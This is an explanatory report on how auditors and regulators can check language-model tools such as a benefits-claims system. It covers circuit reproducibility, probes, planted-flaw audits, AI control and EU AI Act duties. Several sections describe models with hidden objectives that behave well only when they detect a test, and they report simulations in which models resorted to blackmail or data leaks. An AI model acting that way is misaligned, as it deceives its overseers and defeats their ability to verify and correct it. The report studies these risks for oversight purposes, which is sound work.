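A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The result was 0.015, and Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

That reply is only partly convincing. Accuracy was as low as 51% for small circuits. If accuracy is how often a circuit prefers the correct one of two names, 51% is about as good as guessing, and two circuits that guess will have a kappa near zero. These circuits passed because only 13 of 3,960 analyses failed on comprehensiveness, the most common of the four scores. Comprehensiveness normally measures how much worse the model performs without the circuit, so a circuit can score well on it and still be unable to do the task alone.

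At the other extreme, accuracy reached 95% and the circuits agreed on 92% of examples. Circuits that accurate would agree on 90.5% even if their errors were unrelated, so kappa is low even though they nearly always give the same answer. The two studies don't really conflict, because Makou and colleagues compared circuits that could do the task, while Mahale included many that apparently couldn't. An auditor should discard any circuit that doesn't reproduce the behaviour before comparing what the rest imply.

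The objection also suggests filing statements about what the model does rather than where it does it. If many circuits do the same thing in different places, auditors may never agree that it happens in "early layers" but could still agree that the model finds the name mentioned only once. Mahale didn't test statements like that.

The test of whether a circuit works also has to be strict. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit during the test, including connections that the search rejected. Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. An auditor given a circuit's accuracy should ask which connections were active when the researchers measured it.

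### Evidence from other models

Other researchers have tested parts of the problem on newer and larger models. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit like an opinion poll result, which would differ slightly with another sample. They resampled their example prompts 100 times and searched for the circuit again each time. They measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap across GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B was 0.56. At that level, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72.

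The circuits were less stable in Llama, the larger and newer model, than in GPT-2. They also varied with the analyst's settings. On one task in Llama, a circuit found with different settings had an overlap of only 0.086 with the most typical one. The researchers tentatively suggest requiring an average overlap above 0.8, over at least 100 resamples, before calling a circuit stable. At an overlap of 0.8, two circuits with 100 connections each would share about 89 of them.

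Some of this instability is noise, which better methods can reduce. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) developed a new search method. In models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, its circuits overlapped between samples at least as much as those from the leading method. But they also found that the models used different circuits for differently worded versions of the same task. In GPT-2 small, the sentence patterns for one grammatical task fell into two groups whose circuits had almost nothing in common. More data won't remove that difference, so an explanation based on one wording of a benefit claim may not apply to another.

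A model's answer to a single question can also have non-overlapping explanations. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* (Scar). When Yavuz gave 12 chosen neurons the values they have when the model is asked who the main character is, the models answered "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 combinations of the 12 neurons. Among the questions where changing all 12 together changed the model's preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone in 3 of 10 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

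Another experiment shows how a misleading explanation can pass the usual checks. In a smaller Qwen model, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero on questions about capital cities, which cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. When Yavuz instead gave the first 12 neurons the values they had on other capital questions, almost nothing changed, so there was no sign that they held anything specific to the city in question. An auditor who saw only the comparison with random neurons might conclude that the first 12 store facts about capitals, so auditors should also ask for the test that swaps values between questions.

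These were all small studies of small models, and none repeated Mahale's full set of choices. They make it unlikely that the problem is limited to GPT-2, but they can't show how large it is in the models that agencies buy.

### Can a circuit come with a guarantee?

Some researchers are trying to build stability into the search. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, run an existing search many times, randomly leaving out some of the examples each time. They keep a component only if it appears in nearly all of the runs, rule it out if it appears in almost none, and otherwise make no decision about it. With a stated level of confidence, those decisions then stay the same after any $r$ changes to the set of examples, where

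$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

Here $p$ is the chance of leaving out each example, $\tau$ is the share of runs that must agree, and the brackets mean rounding down. If each run leaves out 90% of the examples on average and 95% of the runs must agree, the guarantee covers any five additions, removals or replacements. In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits were at least as accurate as ordinary ones and had up to 80% fewer connections.

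The guarantee covers changes to the examples, but not a different score or a different way of switching off connections. In Mahale's study, the choice of prompt sample affected the filed statement least. So two auditors could each have a certified circuit and still file contradictory reports because they used different scores. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers other guarantees, which cover small changes to the input and to the values that replace the rest of the model, but these don't determine which score to use either.

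### Agreeing on how to check

Lan and colleagues want researchers to develop shared standards through continuous review. Researchers often report a failed replication or a flaw in a chart in a forum comment or private message, where an auditor is unlikely to find it. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can post such results at any time and link them to the claims they affect. Users would also debate guidelines there, citing experiments as evidence, and professional auditors could use the guidelines that the evidence supports.

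The platform would record what each claim depends on. If the claim that a circuit is important rests on a test, and someone later finds a fault in that test, everyone following the claim would get a warning. Software could help trace these links and suggest how far to trust a claim, but people would make the final judgement.

In one example, auditors examine a model that flags possible heart attacks from short patient descriptions. They first define the behaviour, for example that the model should mark a case as urgent if the patient has chest pressure and pain spreading to the arm. They record the exact model version, code and test cases. Then they check that the altered descriptions used to find the circuit replace the key symptoms but still read naturally, and that the model flags fewer of them as urgent. They wait until after these checks to test whether restoring the supposed circuit's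 activity brings back the right label.

Some researchers worry that standards would come too early or discourage new methods. Lan and colleagues answer that the guidelines should be minimal and easy to revise, and that nobody should rely on them until they have been tested in practice. The platform is only a proposal, and would need many volunteers to do checking work that currently earns little credit.

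Constantly changing guidelines would also be awkward for a regulator, who has to know which version applied when a company filed its explanation. Dated editions would solve that, but deciding what the guidelines should standardize would be harder. If everyone had to use the same settings for all seven of Mahale's choices, the auditors would agree almost automatically, even if the settings were bad. The settings should become standard only if the explanations they produce predict something an auditor can check, such as which new claims the tool will get wrong.

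## Which audit claims need evidence from inside the model?

Many audits don't need a circuit at all. If the benefits agency says that its tool gets fewer than 1% of claims wrong, an auditor can mark a random sample of outputs, and it makes no difference whether two experts would agree about how the model works. Other claims are harder to check from outside:

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence that would settle it | Evidence from inside? |
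|---|---|---|---|
| The system can do something | The tool can read scanned income tables | Correct readings of new tables | No |
| Its error rate stays below a bound | It gets fewer than 1% of claims wrong | A marked random sample of the agency's own claims | No |
| It treats groups alike | Foreign and domestic claimants face the same error rate | Marked samples from both groups, and paired claims that differ only in nationality | No |
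| A factor caused an output | A foreign address led to this refusal | Repeated runs with and without the address | Only to show how |
| A property is absent | No hidden rule favours some claimants | No known test settles it | Yes, alongside other evidence |

A few successes on new cases are enough to show that a system can do something, but failures are much weaker evidence that it can't, because a better prompt might have worked. The claim that a model *can't* help someone build a weapon therefore belongs in the last row, with the other claims of absence.

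An auditor can test for equal treatment using ordinary outputs alone, but the test needs many cases. If the tool gets 2% of domestic claims and 3% of foreign claims wrong, the auditor needs about 3,800 marked claims from each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

An auditor can test whether a foreign address caused a refusal by running the same claim ten times with that address and ten times with a domestic one. The auditor should run this test instead of accepting attribution scores from the provider. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) cites evidence that SHAP, an attribution method, can be rigged to attribute a decision to harmless features and hide the effect of a sensitive one.

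Repeated runs don't show how the address led to the refusal. The model might treat the address as a sign of fraud, or it might fail to find a postcode and treat the form as incomplete. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) gives a medical example. A component that is active for a 72-year-old patient might respond to age or to risk factors in general. Researchers can tell which by testing the component on young patients with many risk factors and old patients with few. The result affects the repair, because removing a component that responds to risk factors in general would also damage sound decisions.

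### Why a clean test record can't prove absence

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, accept that behavioural tests are often enough for claims about bias, robustness and the presence of a capability. They object to using these tests to show that a model has no hidden objective, meaning an aim that shapes its outputs without the developer's knowledge. If a model with such an objective behaves well whenever an input looks like a test, its test record will match that of a model without one.

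Bayes' rule shows why more testing may not help:

$$\text{odds after testing} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{clean record} \mid \text{hidden property})}{P(\text{clean record} \mid \text{no hidden property})}$$

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 5% chance that the tool has a hidden rule. If the rule would cause a visible error in one test case out of 1,000, a tool with the rule has only a 5% chance of passing 3,000 cases without an error. Passing them all would lower the auditor's estimate to about 0.3%. But if the rule never operates during tests, the tool is certain to pass whether or not it has the rule, so the estimate stays at 5% no matter how many cases it passes.

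Seth and Sankarapu cite some evidence that this could happen. In simulations by Lynch and colleagues (2025), models from several companies resorted to blackmail or leaked data when their goals conflicted with their employer's. The models could also distinguish test settings from real deployment. Behavioural tests did find the blackmail, though, so they can show that a harmful property is present even if they can't rule one out.

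Seth and Sankarapu both work at Lexsi Labs. In an earlier paper from the same organisation, they and Sengupta argued that private audits, certification and insurance should be based on interpretability, so they had already taken a public position on the question. Their point about identical test records holds regardless of their affiliation or earlier position, but it doesn't show how common hidden properties are.

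### When a large sample is enough

For most office tools, the agency can avoid needing evidence from inside the model by limiting its audit claims to the tool's outputs. If it knows how often the tool makes wrong decisions, it may not need to know whether the model has a hidden objective. It can estimate that error rate from a sample of live cases, chosen after the tool has processed them so that nothing in the input marks a case as a test. A tool that behaves well only under test conditions would then have no advantage.

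A random sample can still miss errors that have rare triggers. Suppose the tool wrongly approves any claim that mentions a particular employer, and the employer appears in one claim out of 50,000. A random sample of 3,000 has about a 6% chance of including such a claim. If the agency handles 100 claims a day, the tool will make this mistake about once every 500 days, and the agency can probably recover the money. The same error rate could be unacceptable in a system that orders drugs.

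The estimate also assumes that nobody is using the trigger on purpose. A fraudster who found it could put the employer's name on every claim, and the rate in past claims would no longer predict the rate in future ones. Large samples are therefore best suited to failures that do limited harm, can be reversed and are hard for an outsider to provoke.

Defenders of behavioural testing point out that regulators already accept statistical evidence for aircraft and medical devices. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers know more about how those products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions they operate in. This is a good reply for a general-purpose agent with access to email and payments, but a weaker one for a benefits tool that can only answer "grant", "refuse" or "send to a caseworker", because the surrounding software limits what a bad answer can do.

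Another option is to design the deployment so that it stays safe even if the model has a harmful objective, an approach called AI control. Ordinary software might block any payment above £500 until a person approves it. Seth and Sankarapu object that control limits risk only while the deployment rules hold, and that laws often concern the model itself. But an auditor can inspect the payment limit completely, which nobody can yet do with a model's objectives. The limit may well be worth more to the agency than any available evidence about the model's internals.

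### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu compared their argument with 21 governance instruments from 2019 to early 2026. Seventeen are laws, standards or guidelines adopted after 2019, from 13 jurisdictions. The other four, included for comparison, are a 2019 OECD recommendation, a United Nations resolution, a vetoed California bill and the voluntary frameworks of AI companies.

For each instrument $i$, they estimated the access to a system that its accepted evidence assumes, $A_i$, and the access that independent evaluators routinely get, $V_i$. An audit gap exists when

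$$V_i < A_i$$

An instrument is green if there is no gap, amber if special access arrangements could close the gap, and red if evaluators' current tools and access could not. Three are red: the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, California's SB 53, and SB 1047, the vetoed bill that preceded it. Only Singapore's AI Verify toolkit is partly green, because its main claims cover only properties an outsider can measure, such as robustness to specified inputs. One instrument has no colour, and the other 16 are amber.

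The colours don't follow from the formula. In eight of the amber rows, the listed evidence needs only query access. Independent evaluators routinely have that, so by the definition there is no gap and the rows should be green. The evidence for SB 53 and for South Korea's AI Basic Act needs the same access, queries plus documentation, yet one is red and the other amber. The colours seem to reflect a judgement about whether the accepted evidence could support the instrument's claims, rather than who has access.

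The text refers to four red rows, but the table has three, and the researchers checked only four of the 21 rows against the original legal texts. They also concede that many instruments deliberately ask for a documented process instead of proof of a result. Their table is useful for identifying claims that tests can't support, but it doesn't measure how large the problem is.

### What each level of access allows

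The access levels come from a taxonomy in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Seth and Sankarapu rank five of them, from least to most:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Queries and outputs | Capabilities, error rates, differences between groups, and the effect of changing an input |
| Outside-the-box | Documentation, such as summaries of the training data | Whether the provider followed its stated process, and which weaknesses to test for |
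| Grey-box | Some internal data, such as activations or logs, usually under a confidentiality agreement | Whether a probe detects a property on new cases |
| White-box | Full weights, training data and training process | Whether disabling a component changes the output, and whether retraining brings back a harmful behaviour |
| State-embedded | Whatever a state body can demand under its legal powers | Depends on those powers |

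The ranking is approximate. Documentation is useful at every level, and an auditor with the full weights but no training records may still miss the source of a flaw. The last level describes who does the checking more than what they can see.

In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) argues that an auditor's access to a model should match the scope of the audit, with due regard for privacy, security and trade secrets, so more access isn't always better. In one of his examples, access to the weights does help. If a provider says that a model's guardrails are robust, an auditor who has the weights can retrain the model slightly and see whether the guardrails survive, which queries alone would not reveal.

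Diakopoulos also notes that an audit may need access to more than one organisation, because deployers often rely on someone else's model. The benefits agency can show an auditor its prompts, retrieved documents and past decisions, while the model's provider may allow only queries. The auditor could then trace a wrong refusal to an outdated document but could not test an explanation that depends on the model's activations.

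The main independent evaluators also work mostly from outputs. Seth and Sankarapu describe the voluntary access that four of them had in 2024 and 2025:

| Evaluator | What it tests | Usual access |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Capabilities and dangerous uses, on more than 30 leading models | Queries, with some internal access to a subset of models |
| METR | How long a task AI agents can complete | Queries, under confidentiality agreements |
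| Apollo Research | Deception and scheming | Queries and extra documentation |
| FAR.AI | Ways around safeguards | Queries, with special access for particular tests |

None of the four routinely published internal evidence that another evaluator could reproduce. Their reports can show that a model deceived someone in a test, but a finding of no deception would have the weakness described above.

### Looking for flaws that someone planted

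Researchers can test how well auditors detect hidden properties by planting one in a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic had teams examine a model with a hidden objective, without telling them what the objective was. According to Seth and Sankarapu, teams with interpretability tools did materially better than a team without access to the data.

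This comparison can't show how much the tools contributed, because the weaker team also lacked the training data. Searching that data might have exposed the objective without analyzing activations. A clearer test would give every team the same data and only some teams the tools. The better-equipped teams also had weights and activations, which outside evaluators rarely get.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) tested whether linear probes could detect strategic deception. Seth and Sankarapu report that the probes separated honest from deceptive responses with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. They caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. These probes did far better than most of the hallucination probes described earlier, but if one response in 10,000 were deceptive, they would still raise about 100 false alarms for each deceptive response they caught.

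Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) have since built AuditBench, a set of models with planted hidden behaviours on which researchers can compare auditing techniques. In another Anthropic exercise, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) concluded that an audit before release can catch an overt saboteur. That conclusion is limited to overt sabotage, whereas the claim that most needs evidence from inside the model concerns sabotage that doesn't show in its behaviour. Results for evidence from inside the model are also mixed. Seth and Sankarapu cite work in which automatically labelled features detected deception poorly.

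### Does success on planted flaws carry over?

The advantage of planted flaws is that researchers know the right answer. Barez proposes four kinds: backdoors, which are harmful behaviours set off by a chosen trigger; biases added by extra training; altered facts; and written reasoning that doesn't match how the model reaches its answer. For each, researchers can count how often auditors find the flaw and how often they raise a false alarm.

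The value of a clean audit depends heavily on whether those rates also apply to flaws that nobody planted. Suppose five models in 100 have a serious hidden flaw of this kind, and auditors wrongly report a flaw in 20% of sound models. If they find 90% of the flawed models, they will clear 76 sound models and, on average, 0.5 flawed ones, so a cleared model has a 0.7% chance of being flawed. If they find only 30%, they will clear 3.5 flawed models on average, and the chance is 4.4%, barely below the 5% before the audit.

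Auditors would probably detect natural flaws at a lower rate than planted ones. Researchers usually plant a flaw by training the model briefly on a narrow set of examples, which may leave a more concentrated trace than a flaw that develops over the whole of training. Auditors in an exercise also tend to expect to find something, so they may search longer than they would in routine work. Including some sound models in the exercise would help counter that expectation and show how often auditors report flaws that don't exist.

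A provider could also train a model to do well on the audit. Seth and Sankarapu warn that training could create a neat pattern that a probe can detect but that has little effect in real use. Good audit results would then come from the provider's preparation.

A fairer test would use flaws that users discovered only after a model's release. Researchers could give auditors the original version of the model, without telling them about the flaw, and see whether they find it. Few cases would be suitable, and the auditors would have to be people who hadn't already heard about the flaw, but the test would directly measure auditors' success at finding natural flaws.

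### A trial of combined evidence

Seth and Sankarapu propose a trial in which a provider supports a specific claim with three kinds of evidence from inside the model, as well as ordinary test results. One of their examples is the claim that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons.

The provider would have to supply:

- a probe that recognises the relevant requests, with an AUROC of at least 0.95 on new cases;
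- an ablation result showing that the refusal rate falls by at least 1.5 standard deviations when certain components are disabled;
- a comparison showing that the probe's pattern or the circuit appeared during safety training and not before.

An independent evaluator would repeat each analysis in a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that keeps the weights secret. The computing budget would be fixed in advance, for example at one day on a single high-end chip. The evaluator would publish the outcome even if the results didn't reproduce. The researchers say that enclaves can already handle probes and smaller ablation tests on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but full tests on models with more than 405 billion parameters are not yet feasible.

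A strong objection to requiring evidence from inside a model is that it could be as weak as the outside evidence it replaces. Requiring several methods to agree reduces that risk, although the methods could all share a fault, such as an unrepresentative set of test requests.

The trial also wouldn't settle the claims that motivated it, because it accepts only claims that an evaluator can check on a set of cases. It could test "the model refuses these requests" but not "the model has no hidden objectives." A model could refuse reliably through exactly the mechanism the provider describes and still have a hidden objective. Sharkey and colleagues list as an open question whether anyone can verify that a specific harmful mechanism is absent.

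### Eight requirements for a mechanistic audit

*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, argues that an audit from inside a model must meet eight requirements. They cover four jobs:

- Experts in the field where the system operates, such as medicine, define the safety property.
- Technical auditors find the relevant circuits and validate them.
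- The explanation reaches those experts in their own terms, with an estimate of its coverage.
- After any correction, auditors verify that it lasts and check its side effects.

The paper concludes that current methods fail on two of the eight. They can't find circuits automatically at scale or translate their findings faithfully into the experts' concepts with a statement of how much is covered.

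Coverage is especially important for claims of absence. Suppose auditors explain 60% of what drives the benefits tool's refusals and find no use of nationality. The remaining 40% could contain a rule based on nationality, so the finding doesn't support the claim that the tool ignores nationality. Without a coverage figure, the agency wouldn't know how much remained unexplained.

Barez sets out a research agenda for a similar kind of audit and proposes a test of whether a translation works. Researchers would give doctors predictions that contain planted errors and compare how many they catch with the explanation, with no explanation, and with the model's own written reasoning. They would also count how often the explanation leads doctors to reject a correct prediction. This is a much better standard than asking doctors whether the explanation was helpful, since a persuasive explanation of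 a wrong answer does harm.

Corrections to a model also need careful checking. If developers reduce its reliance on a patient's age, it may start to rely on date of birth instead. Barez recommends that auditors look for such substitutes, test the model's other abilities, and check whether clever prompts or a little retraining bring the old behaviour back.

One of the agenda's examples shows how an expert correction could go wrong. A patient has a cough and feels out of breath after a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection. The explanation shows that the model gave little weight to the flight, and the example treats jet lag as the more rational diagnosis. But breathlessness after a long flight is a well-known warning sign of a blood clot in the lungs, which can be fatal. The explanation correctly identifies the neglected fact, but the proposed correction still directs the doctor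 to a harmless condition. Barez wants corrections to be permanent, so a mistake like this would affect later patients too.

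## What do current laws and supervisors require?

The main EU and US rules on AI don't require anyone to explain a model's answer by tracing the circuits inside the model. The broadest of these laws, the European Union's AI Act, requires test results, technical documentation and human oversight for high-risk systems, but it mostly lets the provider decide how good the results must be. US rules either cover one sector, such as credit, or address catastrophes that the most capable models might cause.

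The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring or deciding who is eligible for public benefits. AI is also high-risk in some products, such as medical devices, that are covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The benefits agency's tool falls under Annex III.

### When the EU duties start

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties. It came into force six days before the duties were due to start for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for those systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products.

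If a system is already in use on the relevant date, the Act applies to it only after a significant change to its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The benefits agency could therefore install a tool in November 2027, leave its design unchanged and have almost three years before the high-risk duties apply.

The regulation doesn't specify whether replacing the language model inside a tool is a significant change of design. It probably should count as one, because test results for one model version are weak evidence of how the next will behave. A provider that updates its model every month has an incentive to argue otherwise.

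The delay happened mainly because the harmonised standards were late. National authorities were also behind schedule. Harmonised standards are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will start even if the standards are unfinished. A provider without a standard to follow has to describe in its technical file how it met each requirement.

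### What five provisions demand

The European Commission's online pages for *Article 13*, *Article 15*, *Article 86* and *Annex IV* give the current, amended wording of four of the provisions below. For Article 14, the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the full text with the changes marked. The last column is a judgement about which evidence would be enough, since the Act rarely specifies it.

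| Provision | What it demands | What it leaves undefined | Evidence that could meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Output that deployers can interpret and use appropriately, with instructions | How much a deployer has to understand | Documentation, backed by test results for each type of case |
| Article 14 | People who can understand the system's limits, override it and stop it | How many errors they have to catch | Tests in which reviewers face planted errors |
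| Article 15 | An appropriate level of accuracy and robustness | The level and the way to measure it | Marked random samples, repeated runs and reworded inputs |
| Article 86 | A clear and meaningful explanation for a person affected by a decision | Which details make it meaningful | Records of the decision, and runs with and without a suspected factor |
| Annex IV | A technical file on design, testing and monitoring | How far the description of the system's logic has to go | Documentation and signed test reports |

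Mechanistic evidence could support any of these, but none of them depends on it.

### Accuracy without a pass mark

Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't set an error rate. Under Article 9, the provider has to test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it fixed beforehand, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. The provider therefore can't choose the pass mark after seeing the results, but it can still choose an easy metric. The Commission's only task here is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15's rules on both subjects.

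High-risk systems must also perform consistently in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. This seems to mean that a system's overall performance must hold steady. A tool that grants a claim on Monday and refuses the same claim on Tuesday might still comply if its error rate stays the same. Regulators who want repeatable outputs should therefore ask for repeatability explicitly, as a robustness metric with its own threshold.

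The providers of the benefits agency's tools A and B would both declare 95% accuracy. Article 13 does more to distinguish the tools by requiring the instructions to include any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy. Tool A's provider has to mention foreign income if it knows about the pattern. Tool B's provider has no pattern to report, so Tool B's instructions could look better even though its errors are harder to manage. The rule also gives providers some reason not to look too hard for patterns, although their duty to identify foreseeable risks limits this incentive.

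The European Parliament and Council list "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the high-risk requirements address. The EU AI Act requires providers to declare accuracy, but not how well a confidence score separates right outputs from wrong ones. An agency that wants a measure of this, such as an AUROC or a risk–coverage curve, should require it in the purchase contract.

### Oversight and the technical file

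Article 14 requires the provider to supply the system in a way that lets human overseers understand its limits, notice anomalies, ignore its output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. It does not require proof that overseers catch errors. A provider could point to a training course and a stop button even if reviewers still approved wrong answers as often as they did in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues. An inspector would learn more by planting known errors in the queue and checking how many reviewers catch than by reading the training records.

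The overseers must also be able to interpret output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". A display of the words that influenced the output, or a warning from a probe, could help here. But such tools are only an example in this wording, and a provider that offers one doesn't have to show that it improves anyone's decisions.

The technical file has the most demanding list of contents. Annex IV requires it to cover the system's "general logic", the goal that the developers set for it and how much its various parameters matter. The last requirement suits a credit-scoring formula, where one parameter might be the weight given to income. A language model has billions of parameters, hardly any of which mean anything on their own. Most providers will probably describe how they trained the model and how its parts fit together, but an auditor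 can learn little from that about a particular refusal.

If a provider files a circuit as an explanation, the Annex does not require anyone to test whether another analyst would find the same circuit, so it has no equivalent of Mahale's filing rule.

Other parts of the file are more useful to an auditor. The provider must include dated and signed test reports, accuracy for specific groups of people where applicable, and an argument that its chosen metrics suit the system. It must also record relevant changes to the system over its lifetime. An auditor can compare the figures in the file with those in the instructions given to the agency and ask why any differ. Small and medium-sized companies can provide the required information in a simplified form.

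### What an affected person can ask for

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer, such as a benefits agency, not the company that built the model. The right applies when the deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not cover critical infrastructure systems.

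The agency has to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. It might write that the tool read the claimant's foreign income as €2,400 a month, that this is above the limit, and that a caseworker approved the refusal without opening the payslip. The claimant can see at once whether the figure is wrong, without knowing anything about the model's activations.

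*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that an explanation must let people challenge a decision effectively. A clear explanation that gives the wrong reason would not meet that standard. An agency therefore shouldn't copy a model's written reasoning into a decision letter without checking the reason by running the model repeatedly.

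It is unclear when this right starts. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026, and the omnibus didn't postpone that article. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A claimant refused in late 2026 could argue that the right already exists, and the agency could reply that its tool isn't yet high-risk in law. The agency probably has the better argument, because the Act also exempts systems already in use when the high-risk rules begin, until their design changes significantly. EU data protection law may give the claimant a separate right to an explanation in the meantime.

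### Duties on the model's supplier

The Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These duties began in August 2025, and the omnibus did not change that date. Most providers must keep technical documentation. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)* shows that this documentation starts with a general description of the model and its intended tasks. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this duty, unless the model poses systemic risk. Article 55 adds duties for models that pose systemic risk, including evaluating the model and reducing that risk. Meeting all these duties does not guarantee that a model will be accurate in a particular task, such as reading foreign payslips.

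A company that builds a high-risk tool on someone else's model therefore needs information from the model's supplier. Under the amended Article 25, the two must agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will provide. That agreement would be a good place to ask for token probabilities, notice of model updates or permission to run a probe. The omnibus also allows fines for breaching this duty.

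Anyone who turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, for example by adapting an office chatbot to decide benefit claims, becomes its provider, with all of a provider's duties. The original provider must then supply documentation, describe known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. An agency should read the terms of use before it adapts a chatbot, or it could become responsible for a technical file that it cannot complete.

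The Commission's AI Office can order companies to give it access to their systems and explain them, and it can appoint independent auditors. These powers cover systems whose model and application come from the same company or group, and AI in very large online platforms, with exceptions, especially where a sector has its own supervisor. National authorities supervise most other tools, including those that small vendors build on another company's model.

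### A summary of medical records for triage

Suppose an emergency department in an EU hospital uses a language model to summarize each patient's record in five lines. A nurse uses the summary to decide how soon a doctor should see the patient. One summary omits that the patient takes a blood thinner, so the nurse treats a bump on the head as minor when it could cause a dangerous bleed.

A summariser sold for triage is probably high-risk, because Annex III of the EU AI Act includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. One sold for general paperwork is harder to classify, because classification depends on the tool's intended purpose.

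The European Commission considers a public authority's system high-risk if it checks who is eligible for a mammogram and suggests invitations. A system that only identifies people who need preventive care falls outside that high-risk category, as long as its output isn't put to certain other uses. The Commission has also drafted guidelines on classification. The part on Annex III runs to 148 pages and discusses emergency triage, according to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*.

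The supplier might claim the exception for Annex III systems that don't materially influence a decision, arguing that the summary only prepares the nurse's work. That argument is weak if the nurse reads the summary instead of the record. AKOS's *High-risk AI systems*, guidance from a Slovenian regulator, adds that a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles individuals. Profiling includes automatically evaluating someone's health, so a summary that rates the patient's risk of getting worse would lose the exception, while a plain list of past diagnoses might not. A supplier that relies on the exception still has to document its reasoning and register the system.

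The tool could also be high-risk as a medical device. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, a law firm's copy of the Act, sets out the two conditions: EU product law listed in Annex I covers the tool, and that law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Under EU device rules, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs such an assessment. The choice of route makes a practical difference:

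| | Listed as emergency triage | High-risk only as a medical device |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties start | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Exception for tools with little influence | Possible | No |
| Patient's right under Article 86 | Yes | No |
| Who assesses the tool before sale | Usually the supplier itself | An outside body |

A tool that fits both descriptions goes through the medical-device assessment, which must also cover the AI Act's requirements. On a plain reading, the duties for such a tool start on the earlier date. The Commission may still limit some of the Act's requirements where device law gives equal protection, and has until 2 August 2027 to specify where.

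The supplier first has to decide what accuracy means for a summary. A score based on overlapping words would barely change if a summary left out one drug. A better metric is the share of summaries that omit or misstate something that would change the patient's priority. Finding no such errors in 300 randomly chosen records would support only the claim that the rate is below about 1%. With 200 patients a day, that could still mean two dangerous summaries daily, so the hospital may well want a stricter threshold and a much larger test.

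Oversight is especially difficult here because the summary gives no sign that a fact is missing. The nurse can open the full record, as Article 14 intends, but checking every record would take up the time the summaries save. A simple remedy is to have ordinary software copy the current medicines directly from the hospital's prescribing system and show them beside the summary. An auditor can test that software completely. A probe might flag some other omissions, but the hospital would first have to show that the probe works on the hospital's own records.

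If the patient later asks for an explanation under Article 86, the hospital should be able to say that the nurse relied on a summary that omitted the drug. It can do so only if it stored the summary the nurse saw, because running the model again could produce a different one, perhaps with the drug included.

### Medical devices, banks and credit in the US

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would also first ask what the summariser is intended for, because intended use largely determines whether software is a medical device. US law exempts some software that supports health professionals. Among the conditions are that the professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations and don't rely primarily on those recommendations. Links to the relevant passages in the record would probably meet the review condition better than a language model's own account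 of its reasoning.

The FDA can also approve a plan for future changes to a device. This helps a manufacturer that controls its own model, but one that rents a model from another company may not know about the next change early enough to plan for it.

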